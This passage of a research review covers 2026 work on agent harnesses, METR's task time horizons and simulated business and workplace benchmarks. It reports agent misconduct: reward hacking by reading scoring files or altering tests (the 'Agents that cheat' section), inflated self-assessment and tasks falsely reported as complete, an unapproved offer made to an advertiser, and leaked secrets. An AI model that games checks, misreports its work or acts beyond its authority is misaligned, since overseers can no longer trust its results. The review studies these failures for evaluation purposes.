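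### Which parts account for the gain

Three projects from 2026 measured such devices on larger sets of tasks. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which is built on top of existing harnesses, divides a job among three roles. A manager keeps the record of what the agent has done and sets the next subtask, but cannot operate the computer. An executor with a fresh context carries out the subtask. An auditor inspects the files and screens but cannot change them, and the manager records something as complete only if the auditor found evidence for it.

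*OneDayAgent* (Zheng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) splits a request into up to six subtasks, compresses the history when it grows too long, and checks the final product against the original request. If the check fails, the agent repairs the faulty part.

In *Remember When It Matters*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did not change the working agent but added a second one to watch it. After each step, this memory agent reads the last eight messages, updates its notes, and either inserts a short reminder or does nothing. In one test, an airline customer claimed to have Gold status, but the records showed an ordinary membership. The working agent paid compensation when it worked alone, but not when the memory agent reminded it to rely on the records.

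The table shows the results with and without each addition. WeaveBench tasks combine graphical programs with the command line, AgentIF-OneDay consists of everyday requests involving files and web research, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service. The AgentIF-OneDay figures are average scores, and the others are shares of tasks completed.

| Addition | Model | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
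| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | WeaveBench | 51.8% | 80.7% |
| LongHorizon-Harness | Qwen 3.7-Plus | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 69.7% | 77.2% |
| OneDayAgent's subtasks and checking | GLM-5.2 | AgentIF-OneDay | 77.1% | 82.1% |
| Memory agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 37.6% | 45.9% |
| Memory agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 43.5% | 45.9% |
| Memory agent | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | τ²-Bench | 55.0% | 61.8% |
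| Memory agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | τ²-Bench | 66.2% | 68.7% |

The gain on WeaveBench is by far the largest, but the agent also used 2.3 times as many tokens, and using that many tokens for more attempts might have produced some of the same improvement. Extra computing can't explain the gain on Terminal-Bench, where the agent used 24% fewer tokens. Ma and colleagues also report that completion rose from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, a set of long desktop tasks. That comparison is weaker, because the baseline agent worked through single actions on the screen, while theirs could also use the command line.

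Individual runs suggest what the auditor and the written record contribute. Working alone, Qwen noticed that a window in a network analysis program had stopped responding, then kept trying it for more than 400 steps. With the harness, the manager recorded the failure and told later executors to look for the missing evidence. In another task, Qwen had to standardise a document's headings using LibreOffice, but it edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right, and scored zero. The harness adds the manager, the fresh contexts and the auditor together, so these comparisons can't show how much each contributes.

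In an ablation, which tests parts of a system separately, Zheng and colleagues found that splitting the task and checking the result each raised the score from 77.1% to 80.4%, and that using both raised it to 82.1%. The gains overlap, probably because both help with some of the same tasks. Checking alone added about two minutes to a 28-minute run, while using both nearly doubled the time.

These small gains may partly be luck. Checking changes the product only when it leads to a repair, and checking alone led to repairs in about four of the 104 tasks. But the number of tasks that scored zero fell by seven, from nine to two, so at least three of them must have improved for some other reason, most likely ordinary variation between runs.

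The ablation also doesn't test the memory system, which may be the part that matters most. Zheng and colleagues kept it on throughout, because without it the agent overflowed its context window or lost information it needed to finish. The choice of model mattered more than splitting and checking combined. In the same harness, scores ranged from 61% with Qwen3.6-27B to 82% with GLM-5.2.

One result in Wu and colleagues' ablation doesn't fit their explanation well. On τ²-Bench, Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.0% alone and 61.2% with the full memory agent in the ablation. It still scored 60.8% when the memory agent kept no notes and only commented on recent messages. The notes helped on airline tasks and hurt on telecom tasks. So on average, most of the gain came from having a second, stronger model, Opus 4.6, comment on Sonnet's recent messages.

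Another experiment gives better evidence that memory can help without a stronger adviser. Wu and colleagues trained a 27-billion-parameter model to keep notes for a 122-billion-parameter model, and the larger model's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose from 37.6% to 41.1%, a gain of three tasks out of 85. Before training, the smaller model's reminders had slightly lowered performance on another set of tasks.

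Adding more software around the model doesn't always help. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added five parts to a minimal coding harness, separately and together, and tested them on 200 tasks that required writing whole programs. The most consistent gains came from structured file tools and from sub-agents with specific jobs, such as running two programs on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Compressing the history or adding sub-agents with broad roles like "architecture design" could make results worse. All five parts together raised scores by 7.4 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 6.2 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, both with reasoning turned off.

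### Whether stronger models need less help

The memory agent helped Opus 4.6 less than it helped Sonnet 4.5 on both benchmarks. On Terminal-Bench, Opus's gain was two tasks. Hu and colleagues also found a smaller benefit for a stronger model in public results on software repair. Compared with a minimal harness, OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for the stronger model. But on more open-ended programming, the complex harness tended to help stronger models more, because weaker ones couldn't use it well.

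Anthropic has removed parts of its own harness as its models improved. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer rushed to finish near its context limit, so the resets were no longer needed. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic also stopped dividing projects into stages, and the builder worked coherently for over two hours on a music program. The evaluator now checked the work only at the end, but it still found that the record button switched on and off without recording anything. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the model can reliably do alone.

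Whether a harness helps stronger models less also depends on how one measures the help, as *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) found with small models. On 17 computer-game tasks, Ma and colleagues' harness raised Qwen's average score from 0.524 to 0.733 and Claude Opus 4.7's from 0.680 to 0.809. Qwen gained more points, but the harness closed a similar share of each model's gap to a perfect score, 44% for Qwen and 40% for Opus. The harness also tripled the number of tokens Qwen used, while it reduced Opus's by a third.

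*It's Not the Capability* (2026) also found no steady decline. Across 432 runs, a leading chat model did better with a light harness and a leading reasoning model with a strict one. A company that upgrades its model should therefore test the harness again, ideally by removing one part at a time. When Anthropic first tried cutting many parts at once, performance fell and it couldn't tell which cut was responsible.

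### What several agents add and cost

Adding sub-agents and checkers turns a single-agent system into a multi-agent one. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's 2025 post did not settle whether a single general agent or several specialised ones would work better.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) identifies 14 kinds of failure, in three groups, from failed runs of seven multi-agent systems. Some come from the system's design, such as when an agent repeats finished steps or doesn't stop when it should. Others arise between agents, such as when one withholds information that another needs. The rest are failures to check the result properly. A single agent can also repeat steps or skip a check, so the taxonomy doesn't show that teams do worse than single agents.

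*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, December 2025) compared teams of agents with single agents in 180 combinations of models, team structures and tasks, with the same tools and token budgets. A team with a central coordinator scored about 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research different parts of a question at the same time. Coherence matters most on tasks with many dependent steps, and on a planning task of this kind, every type of team scored 39 to 70% lower than a single agent. Teams also helped little or did harm when a single agent could already score above roughly 45%, though that threshold may have changed since the 2025 models were tested.

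Adding agents can also weaken checking. Srinivasan and colleagues (November 2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why teams sometimes act less safely than single agents on software and consulting tasks. They attributed much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, as agents in teams checked less and more often ignored problems or passed them on. Naming one agent as safety lead reliably helped, and so did having the coordinator publish a safety specification, but group chats and mutual criticism did not. If a shop uses one agent to read messages, another to apply the policy and a third to pay, it should make one of them responsible for confirming that the photograph arrived.

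### A missing ability, or a notebook?

One reading of these results is that the harness makes up for something the model can't do. The context resets fit this reading well, since they worked around a fault in one model and became useless when the next model didn't have it. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows theoretically that a model may be able to carry out every step a harness requires but unable to represent the whole computation by itself.

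But the same is true of people. Someone who can multiply single digits may need paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, and we don't conclude that she can't do arithmetic. On this second reading, a model uses task lists and progress files the way a person uses notes and checklists.

Li and colleagues' records of runs favour the second reading for errors the agent can see. Of 192 signals that something had gone wrong, the model itself began the response to 180. When it diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, it resolved 116 of 133 cases. This is much better than the recovery rates in *Locating Hidden Failures*, probably because many of the errors in that study gave no clear signal.

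The harness often determined whether the model received a usable signal and had time to act on it. PI sets no time limit on commands, and 34 runs stalled on a final command that never finished. GPT mostly avoided this by setting its own limits. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. This ended 48 runs where Kimi K3 kept sending an edit without its contents. In one of them, Kimi had completed a design but written no code when OpenHands stopped it. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

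Errors that the agent doesn't notice fit the first reading better. Li and colleagues found that many of the remaining failures came at the end, when the agent treated its own check as proof that the task was done. A person might make the same mistake. But a checklist helps only someone who applies it honestly, and Anthropic's agents judged their own work so generously that the company had to build a separate evaluator.

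An ablation can't show which reading is right, because a person would also do worse without her notebook. A more informative test would give the agent a blank file and see whether it writes down what it will need and rereads its notes at the right time. The agents in Asterisk's project wrote notes but often failed to return to them.

For unattended work on bounded tasks, the shop can ignore the question and test a fixed model and harness together. The question is harder to ignore when the work is open-ended. In LongHorizon-Harness, the auditor needs criteria for each subtask before it can check anything, and for "Cut our refund costs without annoying good customers", a model has to write those criteria. If the model defines a good customer as one who never asks for a refund, the auditor will check the work against that definition.

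## Measuring the length of tasks agents can finish

METR's 50% time horizon, which Ord treated as a half-life, measures tasks by how long they take humans, because a manager deciding what to delegate thinks in hours and days rather than steps or tokens. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) also gave a reason for measuring length that concerns coherence, namely that agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skills and knowledge needed for single steps.

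### From stopwatch to curve

METR starts with tasks that a program can score. *Time Horizon 1.1* describes the suite METR introduced in January 2026, which has 228 such tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

METR then pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can with the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if three engineers finish in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of tasks have no usable timing, so METR relies on an expert's estimate for them. Estimates are most common for the longest tasks, which matter most for current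 models. Only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more have lengths based on people's times.

METR chooses a harness using a small set of practice tasks, so the result describes a model and a harness together. The agent then attempts each task in six separate runs, with limits on time and tokens. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that reviewers look for cheating before they accept the scores.

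Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S, to the agent's success rate against the logarithm of human time. METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task. At t = h the formula gives 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and the 80% horizon is h · (1/4)^(1/β). For the confidence interval, METR repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the tasks and runs.

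A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, not to how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a 12-hour task in an afternoon. Mollick's nine-hour autonomous run is measured in the machine's time, so it isn't comparable with METR's figure and doesn't imply a long horizon.

As with the thousand separate refunds, METR doesn't count a batch of independent maths problems as a long task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent needs coherence as well as knowledge and skill to succeed at this, so a long horizon is good evidence for the chaining premise on this kind of work.

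The method gives weaker evidence about what a company can delegate. One of its main authors points out in a note for METR (2026) that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. He also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of automation, because an agent that needs help half as often may get into more complicated trouble.

### From minutes to a working week

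| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 minutes | 3 to 10 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
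| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last row comes from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), and the others come from METR's January release. In March, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, so the figures for 2025 are slightly too high compared with the one for Opus 4.6.

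In METR's original data, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. On the newer suite, it doubled every 131 days among models released since 2023, and every 89 days among those released since 2024. The horizon grows about threefold in a year at the seven-month rate and about 17-fold at the 89-day rate.

The suite soon had too few hard tasks, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called it nearly saturated. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 literally, since the suite has few very long tasks and the lengths of many are guesses. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

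METR responded on 20 November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new evaluations of public models on work relevant to AI research. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original suite, and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

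These figures fit the earlier trend. Going from 12 hours to a 40-hour week takes 1.7 doublings, or about six months at the new rate, so the horizon would reach 40 hours in August 2026. Progress was also faster than at least one expert expected. In January, Cotra put the chance of a horizon above about 40 hours by the end of the year at only 20%.

Agents did much worse on tasks that call for judgement. In one, they designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

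To judge how bad the first result is, we would need to know how often the same staff would find a human colleague's proposal useful, since most people's ideas for new evaluations are probably not much good either. But skill at designing evaluations matters a lot when agents work unattended on open-ended tasks, because they have to write their own criteria for success. Writing such criteria is easier than inventing an evaluation that impresses specialists, but both require judging whether a measurement captures what someone wants.

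The usual explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks where success is poorly defined or slow to appear, such as choosing a research direction, than to coding and maths. If that is right, agents may become able to finish longer checkable tasks without improving as much on other tasks.

### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

METR's May 2026 risk report estimated that the best public models succeed 50% of the time on tasks of about 12 hours and 80% of the time on tasks of about 1.5 hours. If the chance of failing were the same in every minute of a task, as Ord's half-life formula assumes, a model that succeeds on 50% of 12-hour tasks would succeed on 80% of 3.9-hour tasks.

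A ratio of eight between the two horizons corresponds to β = 2/3 in METR's formula. With that value, the formula gives the agent a 68% chance of completing a 3.9-hour task and a 31% chance of completing a 40-hour task, compared with 80% and 10% under a constant hazard.

In Zhao's model, an agent's 80% horizon can be less than a quarter of its 50% horizon whether the hazard within each task falls, stays constant or rises, because a mixture of tasks that suit the agent and tasks that don't could produce the same curve of success rate against task length.

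Repeated runs suggest that models consistently finish some tasks of a given length and consistently fail others. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon at the time was 2 hours 17 minutes, in the middle of this range. If it had an even chance on every task, six runs would all have ended the same way on only about 3% of tasks, not two-thirds. Across METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task by the same model agreed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs were independent.

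This makes a 50% success rate much less alarming for a company. The shop can rely on the agent far more than the horizon suggests if its refunds are among the third of tasks that the agent always gets right, but trying again won't help if they are among the third it always gets wrong. The shop has to test the agent on its own refunds to find out, and six successes would not rule out a failure rate of several per cent.

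Some of the gap also comes from how METR fits the curve. The logistic formula assumes that an agent almost never fails very short tasks, but agents sometimes do. Those failures flatten the fitted curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. METR demonstrated this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, which is the headline score, fell from 12 hours to 9 even though the altered results were strictly better.

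Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises their 80% horizons by up to 100%. According to Zhao, Moss (2026) found that the 80% horizon also varies about tenfold depending on whether the task is of typical difficulty for its length or drawn at random.

The failures on easy tasks distort the curve, but they are real, and they matter most to the shop because a refund takes a clerk only a few minutes. An agent that can do half of 12-hour programming tasks may still fail at some five-minute ones, and its 50% horizon doesn't show how many.

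A 99% horizon would be more useful to the shop, but METR doesn't publish one. According to METR's January note, measuring one would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were faulty, even a perfect agent would have a 99% horizon of zero.

### Is human time a good measure of difficulty?

METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for agents rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes people. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's results for 26 models. They used item response theory to estimate how hard each task was for the models, without assuming in advance how difficulty rises with human time. Difficulty rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes.

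A model can go from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4o, at 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an hour, may therefore come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and the growth from one hour to twelve lies outside the flat region.

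The assumption holds less well outside programming. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, found that 76% of tasks that take a person over two hours were hard for agents, but so were 44% of those that take under 30 minutes. Many short tasks were hard because the agent has to see and operate the screen correctly. METR found that horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, while horizons for maths were similar to those for software. Even in programming, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance jobs, and the METR author doesn't know why.

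A time horizon is thus specific to a kind of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles, treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark, not constants of the model. If Opus 4.6's horizon for operating a screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than its 12-hour horizon for software, it would be between 7 and 18 minutes. The shop's agent should therefore call its refund tool directly instead of clicking through the clerks' website.

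### How wrong the hours could be

Measurements of how long tasks take people are noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of experts' estimates within a factor of four. The times recorded for the longest tasks are probably overestimates, just as the highest score on a hard exam usually includes some luck. METR's rough correction lowers the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%.

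Ignoring failed attempts has the opposite effect, making horizons shorter. If an engineer gives up after six hours, the task probably takes longer than that, but METR uses only the times from successful attempts. It leaves failures out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. When *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) included the failed attempts, horizons rose by 28 to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

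None of these changes moved the doubling time by as much as 10%, as one would expect from errors that affect all tasks alike. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would also be half as long, but the ratio between this year's horizon and last year's would stay the same. But ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger engineers, which could affect the trend. Testing this would require data that METR has not released.

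Because horizons double every 3.6 months, an error by a factor of 2.3 equals only about four months of progress. An error of that size hardly matters in a forecast for the next decade, but a company choosing what to delegate this month needs to know whether the horizon is 5 hours or 28.

The choice of tasks matters more. METR's switch to its newer suite in January raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered the horizon of one GPT-4 version by 57%. It also shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131, a bigger change than any in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done extremely well on a handful of public machine learning problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR thinks the high scores are legitimate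 and that the drop shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

Forecasts from the chart are even less reliable. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's data about equally well, and they give similar estimates for the past but very different forecasts. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that extrapolated horizons already far exceed those that OpenAI and Google find in their own internal work.

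### Agents that cheat

A program scores the tasks, so an agent can sometimes pass without doing the work, for example by finding the expected answer in the scoring files or altering the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and manual checks, then has several people review the suspicious runs and correct the scores.

There is no obviously right way to score a run in which the agent cheated. Suppose an agent does a task honestly in two of six runs, fails in two and cheats in two. Its success rate is 33% if METR counts the cheating runs as failures and 67% if METR counts them as successes, as the scoring program does. Leaving those runs out gives 50%, but this assumes that without cheating the agent would have succeeded as often in them as it did in the others. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated often enough that its measured horizon depended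 on which rule METR used.

Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a company using the agent, because a run in which the agent cheats gives it no useful work. But the rule can understate what the agent can do, since an agent that finds a shortcut may never try to do the task properly. A forecaster and a company could therefore reasonably use different scores for the same model.

Cheating is a particular problem for unattended bounded use, which relies on a clear test of success. If the shop's software accepts any refund with an image attached, an agent could get one approved by attaching the shop's own picture of an undamaged kettle, and the software would record a success. METR can catch such tricks because people read the suspicious runs, but no one does this at a shop that leaves its agent unattended.

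### Newcomers and tidy tasks

The professionals METR pays have never seen the project before, and neither have the agents, so the comparison is fair. METR says its two-hour tasks are best thought of as what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Most employers need a comparison with experienced employees, who already know the code and could be much faster. A 12-hour horizon may correspond to considerably less than 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

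An employee's knowledge also affects quality. A clerk who has worked at the shop for three years knows that one supplier's kettles always arrive cracked and that a certain customer has claimed twice for the same broken plate. None of this is in the refund policy. A company can write some of it down for the agent, but METR's tasks don't test whether an agent would find it out.

The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. Each is self-contained and well specified, and a program can check whether the agent succeeded. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR's later work found that their results dropped substantially when their work was judged on overall quality, as when people review code that has passed its tests.

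Making the tasks more realistic is difficult for any evaluator, because developers can train models on any task that a program can grade, and they do so on a huge scale. METR observes in its January note that to avoid overestimating real-world performance, an evaluator has to build gradable tasks that are more realistic than the developers' own.

The suite described in that note also had no tasks in which the agent exchanges several messages with a person, whereas in the shop even a five-minute refund depends on the customer's replies. A very long horizon on the suite would therefore not show whether an agent could handle a project of that length alone or only with the feedback a manager normally gives.

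## Simulated businesses, workplaces and games

METR's suite has no customers who reply, and its tasks end too soon for a decision made a month earlier to matter much. Researchers build simulated companies to add customers who respond and decisions with long-term consequences. The company keeps running after each decision, so early choices limit later ones. An agent that spends the shop's cash on 4,000 kettles in January can't buy fans in June. Feedback also comes late, since customers whose complaints the agent ignores in March may not leave until May. If the agent forgets what it learned or contradicts itself, the company loses money, and a program can measure the loss.

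### Running a company for a year

Vending-Bench (Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson, 2025) put an agent in charge of one vending machine for roughly two thousand messages. The work is simple, but according to *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026), agents still got stuck in "meltdown" loops, invented facts and made legal threats. The breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up, so a full window doesn't explain them.

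Its successor, Vending-Bench 2, lasts a full simulated year and adds hostile suppliers. In both versions, language models write the suppliers' replies, which *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) points out makes runs hard to repeat exactly. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) raises the more serious objection that such a supplier can reward promises no real business would accept. A high score might then partly measure how well one language model can persuade another to give it a discount.

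He and colleagues avoided this by using fixed rules to decide every outcome. Their agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and eight employees. It chooses contracts, assigns staff to them and pays wages that rise with each completed contract. About a third of the clients at least triple the work once the agent accepts their contract, so the company almost always misses the deadline and pays a penalty. The agent can identify these clients only from its record of failures. The harness deletes everything older than 20 turns except the agent's notes, so an agent that doesn't write down which clients to avoid will probably work for them again.

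He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. The table shows seven of them.

| Model | Average final funds | Bankrupt runs | Notes per 100 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.27 million | 0 of 3 | 5.6 |
| GLM-5 | $1.21 million | 0 of 3 | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | over $1 million | 0 of 3 | 10.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $394,000 | 0 of 3 | 0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 4.6 |
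| Gemini 3.1 Pro | under $103,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | $14,000 | 2 of 3 | 0.4 |

Only five of the 12 models made a profit on average, and 14 of the 36 runs ended in bankruptcy. He and colleagues attribute 47% of the bankruptcies to failing to spot the trap clients. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model. Opus 4.6 finished one run with $750,000 and averaged about $1.5 million in the other two, though the runs differed in their random settings.

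Note-taking was the strongest predictor of success, but it wasn't enough. Sonnet 4.6 took more notes than GLM-5 and still went bankrupt twice. In one run it wrote down a correct formula for checking whether its staff could meet a deadline, along with a rule to take one contract at a time. On the next turn it accepted four contracts without inspecting any of them. Every agent had been instructed to run several contracts at once when possible, which partly explains this mistake. The instructions explain less of Grok's mistake. It noted that the company had a month's money left, then took a contract from a client for whom it had never completed one.

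In both cases the agent had the relevant fact in its notes and acted against it, which is incoherence in the strict sense. A longer memory may not help. When He and colleagues varied how much history four models kept, three did better with 30 turns than with 20, but all four eventually got worse as the history grew longer.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is the most surprising, because the same model solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' planning tasks than any classical planner. Here it wrote no notes, although the instructions told it to. Three runs are too few to rank models precisely, but an agent that plans very well from a complete description can apparently fail when it has to discover and remember the rules itself.

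CEO-Bench hides more of the rules. The agent starts a software company with $1 million and no customers, and runs it for 500 simulated days. It uses 34 tools to set prices, buy advertising, fund research and negotiate with large clients, and it can write programs to analyse a database of 19 tables. The 26 groups of customers differ in how much they will pay and what quality they expect. The agent never sees how satisfied they are and has to infer it from cancellations and complaints. Competitors also keep raising customers' expectations.

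Each model had three runs. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 finished any run with more money than they started with, and even the strongest models did not do so consistently. Most of the others went bankrupt. Opus 4.8 attracted many customers early, became passive once it had built up cash, and lost all its customers partway through the simulation. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept them, and it was still adjusting its strategy late in the run.

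No model earned as much as a simple program that followed fixed rules. The comparison is a little unfair if the people who wrote the rules used knowledge of the simulator that the agents had to discover. But the program's success shows that a profitable strategy could be written as simple rules.

Other simulations are designed to resemble a real market more closely. *MerchantBench* (2026) runs for 365 simulated days, bases its changing demand on real online sales data, and reports the result of each order only after a delay. *E-Commerce Bench* has the agent negotiate with suppliers whose underlying prices are the same in every run, so that luck in a conversation affects the results less.

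Running a company for a year without review is open-ended work, and the results from the first half of 2026 count against using agents for it. They are weaker evidence against supervised use, because a person who looked at the accounts once a month would have noticed that the company had no customers.

### A working day among colleagues

A day is a more realistic amount of work to delegate than a year. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2 December 2026) tests agents on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays, each in a different company. The agent has nine business systems, a company handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It must carry out routine duties and a project that spans several departments and includes subtasks only colleagues can complete. New events arrive throughout the day, so the agent has to reprioritize, wait for other people and return to work it had put aside.

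Programs check the business results, the timing and whether the agent did anything prohibited. The agent solves a workday only if it fulfils every responsibility and takes no prohibited action. If the shop used this rule, an agent that paid one refund without a photograph would fail the whole day, even if it handled everything else perfectly.

Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the workdays (39 of 56), and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%. Thirteen of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. Fable is a current model, and its result is impressive because solving a workday means getting through nine hours without a mistake. But if every day carried the same risk of failure, independent of the other days, an agent with a 69.6% success rate would have only a 16% chance of completing a five-day week without a failed day. A company's actual chance could be much higher or lower, depending on whether its days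 resemble the ones Fable solved or the ones it failed.

In *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), an agent spends a day in one of 60 occupations. Language models play its colleagues, who have their own goals and authority and can pressure the agent, refuse its requests or withhold information. According to the paper, the colleagues in ORGWorld instead speak lines that researchers wrote in advance. Barres and colleagues deliberately kept the technical part of the 100 tasks easy, so that the difficulty lies in dealing with other people.

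In one task, the agent is the programming director of a television station, and a network broadcast displaces a local show. GPT-6.2 Astra rebuilt the schedule and told everyone who needed to know. In two of its three attempts, it also offered an advertiser a replacement slot before the sales manager had approved it. In one of those two, it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already received it. A refund agent would create the same problem if it promised a customer her money before the manager agreed.

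Astra, the best agent, solved 68.2% of tasks in a single run and 50.0% in all three attempts. Across the eleven models, agents passed 92.8% of the checks they could meet on their own, but only 69.7% of those that depended on their relationship to other people. Within this second group, they passed 61.3% of the checks on discretion and fairness, such as keeping a secret. Agents often gave a secret away while declining to share it, because their hedging made it easy to guess.

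Raising the reasoning effort reduced cases where agents failed to do something they should by 30%, but reduced cases where they did something they shouldn't by only 10%. This matters for the fourth premise, acceptable failure, because disclosing a secret can't be undone, whereas a late schedule can still be finished the next day.

It also matters for repair, since another language model might not notice this kind of mistake. Barres and colleagues had five models read 446 runs and judge, without seeing the list of checks, whether the agent had handled the day well. Four of the five objected to only 22 to 38% of the failed runs. The models read the two workdays with the unapproved offer 30 times in total, and every time they judged that the agent had done well. The shop therefore has to work out which rules an AI reviewer needs and give it those rules in writing.

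### Finding out what the job is

Requirements in real companies are often scattered among several people. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests whether coding agents can collect them. Each of its 101 assignments starts with a brief handoff. The agent works in a simulated engineering organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what it needs. It has to ask the right people, settle contradictions between their answers and the written records, and then change the code. Hidden tests, which the original code fails, check each requirement.

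The two best of eleven models passed about 63% of these tests but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. To test whether this was because the models didn't learn all the requirements, Xuan gave GPT-6 Astra and Seed Evolving the complete requirements at the start. Their pass rate on the tests rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments.

This result would be strange if failures were independent. An agent that met each of an assignment's six requirements with a probability of 63% would then complete 6% of assignments, and raising the probability to 79% would increase that to 24%. Since completion didn't change, most assignments probably contain at least one part that the agents fail even when they know exactly what to build, so better communication alone would not make them fit to work unattended.

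Agents also missed requirements. Claude Opus 5.5 directed 93% of its first questions about a topic to the right colleague, but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When a colleague put off answering, agents failed to follow up. They also left some requirements unfinished after learning about them, and 31% of the requirements they reported as complete failed the tests. A supervisor therefore has to check the items that the agent lists as complete, as well as those it lists as unfinished.

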